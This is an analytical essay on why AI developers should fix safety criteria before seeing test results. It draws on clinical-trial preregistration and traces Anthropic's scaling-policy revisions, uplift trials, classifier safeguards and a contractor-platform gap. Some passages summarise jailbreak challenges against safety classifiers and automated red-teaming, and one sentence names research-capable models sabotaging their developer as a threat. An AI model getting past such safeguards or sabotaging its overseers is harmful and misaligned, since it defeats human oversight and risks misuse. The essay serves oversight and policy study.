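# Fixing criteria before results arrive in AI safety decisions

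## Why the timing of a criterion matters

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models explains how it will test them for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds any. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers had already announced during 2025 that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed one of their thresholds.

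A criterion for what counts as dangerous constrains a company only if the company sets it before seeing the results. A company that sets it afterward can often interpret the scores to mean that its model is safe. Researchers who run experiments on AI models face the same problem, as do people who give a job to an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) and later have to decide whether the job is done.

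### Terms

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, named in advance, at which a developer says it will act. In its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

An *if-then commitment* attaches an action to the threshold: if a model can do X, we will do Y. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the example of a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer must then make sure that consumers can't easily get that help from it.

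A *decision rule* is more exact because it states before a test which results lead to which action. METR included one in an example protocol for testing whether a model can carry out harmful tasks without human help. Suppose a developer needs to be 95% confident that its model is below a threshold, but after one round of tasks the confidence interval still includes the threshold. Under METR's rule, the developer must either run all the tasks again, with a statistical correction for being able to stop once the results are favorable, or treat the model as above the threshold.

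A *post hoc revision* is a change to a criterion made by people who already know, or can guess, the result it applies to. For example, a developer might set the limit on a test at 60 points, see a new model score 63, and then raise the limit to 70.

*Preregistration* means recording hypotheses, measures and analysis before collecting data, with a date that others can check. For example, the organisers of a heart trial preregister when they enter "death or heart attack within five years" in a public registry as their outcome measure before enrolling any patients. Nosek and colleagues argue in *The preregistration revolution* that this separates predictions from explanations researchers came up with after seeing the data, a distinction that hindsight bias otherwise makes hard to draw. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues for bringing the practice into AI research.

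### How a late choice biases a decision

Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of looking safe on any one test. If the developer chooses one test beforehand and goes by its result, the chance of wrongly clearing the model is 10%.

Now suppose the developer runs five independent tests and picks afterwards which one to rely on. The danger stays in view only if all five tests catch it, and the chance of that is 0.9^5, or about 59%. So the chance that at least one test comes out reassuring is

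1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41.

The developer has done five times as much testing and is four times as likely to get the answer wrong. Nothing is the matter with the tests. If the developer had said beforehand that the model must look safe on at least three of the five, the chance of clearing it would be a little under 1%, and if it had to look safe on all five, one in 100,000. (Stricter rules have a price, since they also hold back more models that are in fact safe.)

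Choosing the criterion after seeing the results also makes a pass weaker evidence for anyone else. Suppose a safe model passes 90% of tests and a dangerous one passes 10%. A pass on a single test named beforehand multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine, because safe models pass nine times as often. A pass picked out of five tests multiplies the odds by only about 2.4, because nearly every safe model passes at least one of the five, and so do 41% of dangerous models. A reader who sees the passing test and never hears of the other four will overestimate the evidence that the model is safe.

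Real tests are rarely independent. If the testers prompt a model badly, it may look harmless on all five, and for tests that tend to err together the figure lies between 10% and 41%. On the other hand, people usually have far more than five options, because they can choose the prompt, the number of attempts, the scoring method and the version of the model. In METR's experience, even identical runs of the same agent on the same task can differ a lot in how often they succeed, so people could get a low score simply by rerunning a test until one came up.

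This can happen without dishonesty when a criterion is vague. *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation* (Evans, 2007) gives a medical example. A trial plan might name "CD4 count", a measure of immune cells, as its endpoint (the outcome by which the organisers will judge the treatment). That could mean the count at week 24, the change since the start, a doubling, or a rise of at least 50 cells. An investigator who looks at all four and reports the best has chosen the criterion after seeing the results, even though the plan hasn't changed.

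### Evidence from clinical trials

Most of the data on requiring people to fix a criterion in advance come from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had registered their outcomes in advance, and none of the earlier ones had.

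This huge drop is weaker evidence about registration than it looks, because registration went from 0% to 100% around 2000 and anything else that changed then could be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for some rival explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo, for example, hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). They could not rule out improvements in ordinary heart care, which leave a new treatment less to add, and they note that the institute was more closely involved in the later trials. Judging by their tables, the outcomes measured also seem to have changed. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, while most of the later trials counted events such as deaths and heart attacks. The gap remains among trials that counted such events, where successes fell from roughly 7 in 14 to 1 in 21, but Kaplan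 and Irvin say their design cannot show causation.

Of the 25 registered trials in the later group, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers could have chosen the primary outcome after seeing the results, they might have reported almost half of these trials as successes.

Registration doesn't stop researchers from switching primary outcomes, either. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, compared registry entries with published articles for 389 trials and found that 130 (33%) had changed a primary outcome. The trials with a change reported effects about 16% larger on average, a modest difference that shrank to 4%, within the range of chance, when the team left out trials with more than two groups of patients.

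Other comparisons are even less clear. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, found larger effects in trials that were not registered in advance, but the result just missed statistical significance. They chose not to enlarge their sample afterwards because they would then have been basing that decision on their own results. Among acupuncture trials, *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* reports significant results in 57.8% of those registered in advance and 51.4% of the rest, which is no real difference and, if anything, is in the opposite direction from the one expected.

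The medical evidence supports a weaker claim than the "57% against 8%" comparison would on its own. People who can change the outcome measure late often do, and their results seem to lean somewhat in the direction they hoped for. With a registry, anyone can spot the change by comparing the entry with the article, but the registry does little if nobody compares them.

The analogy with AI is also imperfect because the organisers of a drug trial usually hope to find an effect, whereas a developer testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find nothing. Finding nothing by accident is much easier than finding an effect by accident. As Karnofsky points out in the Carnegie Endowment piece, a model that appears to lack an ability may show it when prompted differently or given better tools. A threshold fixed in advance is therefore of little use if the testing is half-hearted.

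### The case for changing criteria

Karnofsky also warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards of the day could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. He went further in February 2026 in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the rewriting of Anthropic's framework. He led that rewriting, though his argument doesn't depend on his role. He argues that any rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well, and harder to do the right thing if they didn't. He adds that a bad commitment can take up the time of the people who care most about safety, tempt staff to meet the letter of a requirement but miss its point, and turn people against safety rules in general. He would like readers to judge each revision on its merits, so that it is "hard to change good policies for bad reasons" without being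 hard to change anything at all.

His view from inside the company complicates the case for rigid thresholds. As he reads the old framework, its next level required safeguards that the company could not build in time without nearly halting development, and he felt that this put "distortive pressures" on the company's assessment of risk. If nobody is willing to accept the consequences of crossing a threshold, people make the late choice when they judge whether the model has reached it, rather than when they word it.

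Many safety thresholds were poorly chosen to begin with. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collects complaints that companies define their thresholds loosely and that outsiders cannot verify them. For example, reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the existing thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification. A later, better-argued threshold may well improve on an arbitrary one. But a company can also reinterpret a vague threshold without revising it.

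*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* also argues, on statistical grounds, that valid inference does not require preregistration. This is right in the five-test example if the developer publishes all five results and says how it chose among them, because readers can then do the arithmetic themselves. But they still have to trust that there were only five tests, and a dated plan is one of the few things that would let them check.

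Medical researchers have faced both problems, and in practice they allow changes by people who cannot see which result the data favour. Evans cites a trial of cholesterol-lowering treatment after bypass surgery whose organisers deliberately named no primary endpoint at the start. The decisive scans were five years away, so they chose the endpoint before any results existed to influence them. He contrasts this with a large study of aspirin in doctors. The study's monitoring committee recommended stopping because a benefit on the primary endpoint, total mortality, looked unlikely. The data showed fewer heart attacks, but the US drug regulator refused to approve aspirin for preventing them because the organisers had not named heart attacks as the endpoint.

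A late change to a criterion can raise doubts even when the rules allow it. In ISCHEMIA, a seven-year heart trial, the primary endpoint went from two components to five 11 months before the trial was expected to finish. From the start, the protocol had allowed an independent panel to make such a change if events were rarer than expected, but *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* still criticised it.

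This kind of blindness is hard for an AI developer to arrange, because the people who understand a threshold well enough to rewrite it tend to work with the new model every day. In its protocol, METR recommends that a developer whose model crosses an early line should often pause and build better tests before doing anything expensive. It also warns that developers will have every opportunity to design those tests to give the answer they want, so it recommends that independent experts scrutinize them.

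Karnofsky is right that changing a criterion does not prove bad faith. But his argument leaves open why the lessons behind such changes so often come just as a model nears the threshold, which has to be settled case by case.

### Four questions for each case

Evans proposes that anyone assessing a changed endpoint ask where the new information came from, whether anybody had looked at the data, and who made the decision. His questions also apply to AI, with small changes.

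1. When did the change come? The best time is before anyone has a result or a strong hunch about one. Evans points out that investigators can have a "sense" of how a trial is going without any formal analysis, and a developer halfway through training a model is in much the same position.

2. In which direction did it go? A developer that loosens a requirement just before its own model would have failed it has more explaining to do than one that tightens it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions of company frameworks and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Some of those may have been sensible corrections. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes, without a change log or a stated reason outsiders struggle to tell adaptation from weakening.

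3. Did the developer disclose it? By Zhu's strict count, 64% of material changes were ones that a reader of the company's own account could not have identified. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention counts as disclosure. Weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). A language model did most of the coding and Zhu was the only human coder, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Medicine is no model here: in a sample of 101 colorectal cancer trials, *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found 23 with a switched primary outcome, and not one of the 23 articles mentioned it.

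4. Who judged the result? Evans treats the choice of decision-maker as the most important point, and wants people who have not seen the data and, where possible, an outside committee. In AI the developer usually writes the criterion, runs the test and reads the result.

### Ways of binding oneself

Developers and researchers have several means of making a late change harder, or at least easier to notice.

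- Public text: the developer publishes the criterion, so that anyone can compare it with what the company later does.
- Change log: the developer lists what it altered in each new version, or publishes a marked-up copy (a "redline") that shows every edit, as Anthropic has done for most recent versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.
- Dated record: the developer or researcher lodges the criterion with a registry or archive that stamps the date and keeps the old versions, which settles any later argument about what came first.
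- Outside judge: somebody with no stake in the answer reviews the evidence, or decides whether the result meets the criterion.
- Law: a legislature turns the promise into a duty, as California did with a statute, SB 53, that obliges large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and post any material change within thirty days together with a justification (which, as Zhu points out, can explain why a framework changed without listing what changed).

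## Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, its safety framework was already public and included a change log, so readers can trace three of its criteria from their first wording to the release. Anthropic had dropped a promise about the next level of risk seven weeks before the release and narrowed a security requirement eight days before it. In a biology trial, the model's result was within the limit for acceptable risk, but the company switched on stricter safeguards anyway.

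### AI Safety Levels

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter precautions at higher levels. In October 2024, Anthropic redefined the levels as the precautions themselves. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when Opus 4 came out. It required every model to meet ASL-2, a baseline that included training the model to refuse harmful requests and security able to stop most opportunistic attackers. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the policy, Anthropic would judge this help against what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

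Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that judgement, then shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults about the policy.

Level 3 has one standard for misuse and another for theft. The misuse standard, called the Deployment Standard, required Anthropic's safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. Anthropic needed several layers of defence, and had to show through adversarial testing that people with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get consistent help. It also had to repair breaches quickly, specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was working, and set criteria for giving trusted users a less restricted model.

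The Security Standard protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without safeguards. The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and governments that use broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover governments that single out Anthropic. The company expected meeting the standard to take 5–10% of its staff.

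If a model needed level 3 safeguards before they were ready, the two executives could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Without such measures, the company had to withdraw the model or delete the weights.

### The promise to define level 4

In 2023 Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASL) 2 and 3 and made a commitment "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The order matters because a company needs to know where level 3 ends before it has a model that might be past that point.

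Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, loosened how Anthropic would test for every level. The original policy had named its tests in advance, but the new one required an argument, based on whatever tests were needed, that the model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained in the change log that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Both points are fair, but the change also removed the part of the policy that outsiders could check most easily.

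Version 2.0 also extended the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. A fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale that also counts better algorithms, triggers a round sooner. The company said the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of testing well.

With the rewrite, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy and reported four lapses of its own:

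- It had finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy without first amending the policy, which by one reading it had to do.
- Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.
- In one domain the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin for further scaling that the policy called for.

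Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than minimal risk. It deserves credit for disclosing them, since outsiders would probably never have learned of most of them otherwise. The missing techniques are the most worrying of the four, because a model that testers under-prompt looks safer than it is. Anthropic resolved the other three by changing the rules to match what its teams had done. Doubling the testing interval is a large change to make in response to a three-day delay, although fewer and better tests may well be the right trade-off, and no model was then known to be at the threshold.

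Anthropic kept the promise about level 4 in this rewrite but dropped it in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. It wrote in the change log that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to define tests for each level before reaching the one below, because dangerous abilities don't come grouped in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. In the shorter summary on its website, the company mentioned the new commitment but not the old one.

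On the day of the Opus 4 release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the 2023 promise with the current policy. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. This answer is odd because the company's own change log dates the decision to March 2025. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define thresholds for level 4.

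Anthropic partly kept its original promise. Version 2.1 had added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and Anthropic expected such a model to need level 4 safeguards. But it left describing those safeguards to "a future update", and Obsolete pointed out that the original promise had also covered tests that would give warning of level 4.

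Anthropic ran level 4 tests on Opus 4, but described its work on these threats in the system card as "still preliminary", and two of its three biology tests had no fixed pass mark. The third consisted of six computational tasks, with lower and upper bounds that outside partners had helped set. The models scored clearly below the lower bound on four tasks, but a substantial number of answers exceeded that bound on the other two. Anthropic noted that models could score very highly on some of the tasks by looking up published answers. This is plausible, but Anthropic noticed it only while running the tasks.

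The conclusion that Opus 4 was well short of level 4 still looks right. On these tests the model did about as well as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and an outside expert found it no more helpful overall. In a report that WDBO covered in September 2026, Anthropic still placed Opus 4 "well below" the point where it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. Anthropic was judging its own model, though by then it was no longer willing to say the same of its newest ones.

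Whether Anthropic broke the promise depends on whether a company can break a promise it has already withdrawn, and on whether Anthropic had "reached" level 3. A comment on a forum copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* raised the second question. Anthropic had adopted level 3 as a precaution, without determining that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, so perhaps it had never "reached" that level. On that reading, Anthropic kept to the wording of the promise but not its purpose. Once the company treated Opus 4 as a level 3 model, its policy required it to check that level 4 was unnecessary, and it needed the promised definition to do so.

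### The biology uplift trial

In the system card for Opus 4, Anthropic described a trial that tested whether the model helps people plan a biological attack. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group could use only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. Uplift was the average score with a model divided by the average score without one.

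In Anthropic's threat analysis, uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk at acceptable levels, and uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. The system card doesn't date these thresholds, so readers can't tell from it alone whether they came before the scores.

The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. The uplift of 2.53 times was below the limit for acceptable risk, and every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic still concluded that the result was too close to the limit to rule out the need for level 3.

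The arithmetic supports this caution. If the control group had averaged 22%, the same Opus 4 score would have given an uplift of 2.86 times, above the 2.8 threshold. With 8 to 10 people in a group, one or two weaker plans could move an average by that much, so a trial of this size cannot measure uplift nearly as precisely as the threshold requires.

No model could have reached the upper mark of 5 times uplift in this trial. The control group scored 25% and a score can't exceed 100%, so the largest possible uplift was 4 times. The card gives an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which was also out of reach if it means the gap between the two averages. Anthropic could not have known the control group's score when it planned the trial, which is a weakness of any mark expressed as a ratio.

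The trial was one of several tests for level 3. These are the ones with a fixed mark, along with the results for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released the same day:

| Test | Mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules level 3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
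| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Average expert score (22.1%) | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 | 17 |
| Evading DNA-synthesis screening | A complete, viable design that evades several screens | Not reached | Not reached |
| Laboratory knowledge (four tasks) | Human level on all four | Three of four | Not reached |

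A company that wanted to clear Opus 4 could have used this table to argue for doing so, by emphasizing the planning trial, the knowledge questions and the screening test. Anthropic gave weight to the worrying results, including a report from Deloitte's biosecurity staff that the model substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process. The policy encouraged this because the company had to demonstrate safety, and mixed results don't do that.

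Claude Sonnet 4 scored above the 50% threshold for ruling out level 3 on both virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's own design called for further evaluation. Anthropic kept the model at level 2, citing the planning trial and the expert testing. It acknowledged that the trial had used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4, and planned more testing that it did not expect to change the decision. Both decisions are defensible, but Anthropic interpreted the same thresholds strictly for Opus 4 and leniently for Sonnet 4, so the outcomes depended largely on the judgement of the people interpreting the results.

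Caution was also fairly easy by then. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started building the safeguards while its best model still didn't need them, because it expected a coming model might. The blocking covered a narrow set of topics, so most customers would never encounter it. Karnofsky had complained that the old policy could distort the assessment of risk by setting requirements that were too hard to meet. Anthropic had already done most of the work to meet this one, and when it was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 needed the safeguards, it applied them.

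Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a weak proxy for building a weapon, and later trials had novices work in a real laboratory. Even so, few companies had tried to measure uplift in people at all. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven AI developers, lists one such trial by Anthropic and none by the other six.

### The security standard, narrowed eight days before release

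Before 14 May 2025, the only insiders the Security Standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

The new footnote defines "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can ask for temporary access. Under the new wording, Anthropic no longer had to be highly protected against, for example, an engineer who works with the weights every day and decides to sell them to a criminal gang.

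Anthropic called this a "minor revision". Its change log argued that the weapons threat at level 3 involves large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any question) than through theft. The few employees able to steal the weights hardly alter that risk. Level 3 security also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic argued that the main danger from those models is that they commit sabotage inside the company, which doesn't depend on theft either.

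Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected the day after the release. He granted that theft might matter little for amateur bioweapons, though a stolen model could still spread widely if people wanted it for other reasons. He thought the argument was much weaker for AI research, since a careless or hostile group could use a stolen model to speed up its own work. Level 3 also has to suffice until a model reaches level 4, so its security must be strong enough for the most capable model in that range.

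He was also unsure that the change was small. Anthropic had not explained which systems "process model weights", and if the phrase covers most of the ways staff run models, a large share of technical employees might fall outside the standard. Outside criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that isn't secure against its employees may not be secure against criminals either. Employees would also no longer be able to check whether the company meets its own standard simply by asking themselves how easily they could steal the weights.

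The timing bothered him most. The policy required level 3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out level 3. If the company had reached that point before 14 May with security that met only the narrower standard, it had been in breach of its policy until it changed the text. Greenblatt did not claim to know that this had happened, and he offered several innocent explanations:

- Anthropic may have met the old standard with measures that were too expensive to keep up for long.
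- It may have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the change took effect.
- A late security review may have found a gap, which the company covered with temporary measures.
- It may have decided that Opus 4 needed level 3 only after 14 May, though this would mean deciding barely a week before release, and he hoped it wasn't so.

The policy allowed interim measures, which makes the first three more plausible. Anthropic could therefore handle a shortfall under the policy without changing the standard.

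In the change log, Anthropic explained why it thought the old requirement was unnecessary, but not when it had reached that view or why it acted that week. When Obsolete asked what a commitment is worth if the company can retract it, a spokesperson rejected the idea that the policy "can be updated at any time" and said that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. This procedure exists, but most of the people involved in it also had an interest in the release.

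Another reader defended the change with an argument close to Karnofsky's, saying that people learn most about a poorly understood risk as the critical moment approaches, so an unbiased company would sometimes lower a requirement late. The reader conceded that outsiders would struggle to tell such a change from a biased one. Greenblatt replied that outsiders can press for a better policy only if they have time to read the proposed one before it takes effect. He wanted a norm against substantially weakening requirements late, with any company that departs from it expected to give a good explanation. The other reader was fairly sympathetic and suggested that companies allow at least a short public comment period before each change.

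Greenblatt seems right that criteria should be fixed in advance, even if Anthropic was right about insiders. The argument about jailbreaks and theft doesn't depend on any test of Opus 4, so the company could have made it months earlier, when nobody would have had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the change and a marked-up copy before the release, which made Greenblatt's objection possible, as he acknowledged. He also thought that other companies' security commitments were worse.

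In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026), a commentator who reviews AI developers' safety documents, describes a pattern that fits both the security change and the uplift trial. He expects the leading companies to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it is obviously risky, whatever the rules say, and to rewrite the threshold when a crossing looks harmless to them. He would like them to honour thresholds even in cases that seem not to count, because "you should expect rationalizations to occur as you rush to make releases".

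Sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document of the same name. By then the surrounding policy had changed a great deal. Anthropic had replaced its commitment to pause in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix of notes on the safety levels.

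### How the safeguards worked afterwards

The main level 3 safeguard against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read what users ask and what Claude answers, and block material that would help with a weapon. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that these and the company's other measures met the standard. Anthropic first had to decide what "robust to persistent attempts" meant. It acknowledged that the phrase had several reasonable readings, found no sound basis for setting a number, and took it to mean putting "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm. Anthropic was open about its interpretation, but published it together with the claim to have met it.

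The evidence for the obstacles was fairly good. In a public challenge against earlier classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got past them on all eight, after an estimated average of 50 hours of work per person. The deployed classifiers were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat, but they blocked 98.3% of a set of known attacks, compared with 93.1% for an earlier version. In a separate trial, eight novices with a working jailbreak planned no better than eight with only internet search, even with an extra day.

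Attackers have since become faster. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that its own automated system had matched or beaten the best human attack on its biological weapons classifiers in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system took one or two days, while the human contests had run for weeks or months. Anthropic can use it to find holes before others do, but the amount of skilled human labour required is no longer a good measure of how difficult an attack is.

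The largest known failure came from a setting meant for internal use, not from a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes it, drawing on the Risk Report that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026. From May 2025, when the company first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the setting switched off the blocking classifiers on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting also switched off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, which helps to explain why nobody noticed for eleven months.

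So one channel lacked the main safeguard from the day Anthropic declared that it met the standard. In the May 2025 report, the company had written that it manually vetted any user whose access bypassed the classifiers. But outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. The company had also promised to test regularly whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products, and had expected classifier outages to be "rare".

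When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had typed. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

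Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and its threat model is based on weeks of sustained help. That conclusion is reasonable, though it relies on one model's search of a huge number of transcripts. Anthropic was less reassuring about its other controls, writing that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also revisited its first Risk Report, from February 2026, which had overlooked the contractor platforms, and raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

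*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a smaller breach on a contractor platform that spring. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. The Next Web adds that the model was running without the blocking classifiers, and that Anthropic learned of the breach through an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

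Anthropic found the eleven-month gap, investigated it and graded its seriousness. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. Zvi, who was otherwise impressed by how much the company had disclosed, thought the Trust should at least request one for the next report.

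## Anthropic's replacement of its pause commitment, February 2026

Anthropic built the safeguards it applied to Claude Opus 4, but it came to doubt that it could build them for the next level up. On 24 February 2026, it withdrew its promise to pause if it couldn't.

### The old promise

In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could protect them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, the company called this perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. When it rewrote the policy in October 2024, it said in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that it kept its "core commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

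Version 2.2, in force until February 2026, explained how a pause in training would work. If a model needed level 3 security that Anthropic didn't yet have, the company would compare any new model with it during the new model's training. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would pause training until it had put the security in place and established that it was sufficient.

The pause commitment had an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version of the policy. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic itself would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including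 the risk from its own models, and work hard to persuade the US government to act.

By early 2026 the levels at issue were those above 3. Anthropic had never fully defined level 4, but it had described the security standard as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Karnofsky thought the company couldn't build such protection in time without nearly halting development. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. A pause to catch up might have lasted years.

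### What version 3.0 contains

The core of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is a table. For each dangerous ability, one column lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another lists what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

Anthropic's recommendations for developers can differ greatly from its own plans. For a model that could help a team of experts make a new biological weapon far worse than COVID-19, it recommends that the developer make a strong argument that such teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require security at about SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend its level 3 protections to more kinds of use and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to such threats.

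Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards but kept the safeguards it already had, a point Williams and Freund stress in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. They also note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explanation.

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls them "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments.

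Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. It must describe the threats, the evidence about what its models can do, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals impose much of the same risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

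Anthropic could therefore conclude that the risk is high and still release the model, provided that it explains why. Apart from some terms about competitors, version 3.0 sets no level of risk at which the company must stop. In version 3.1, five weeks later, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

### Anthropic's three reasons

The first reason Anthropic gave was that its thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to determine the risk, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time a trial ends.

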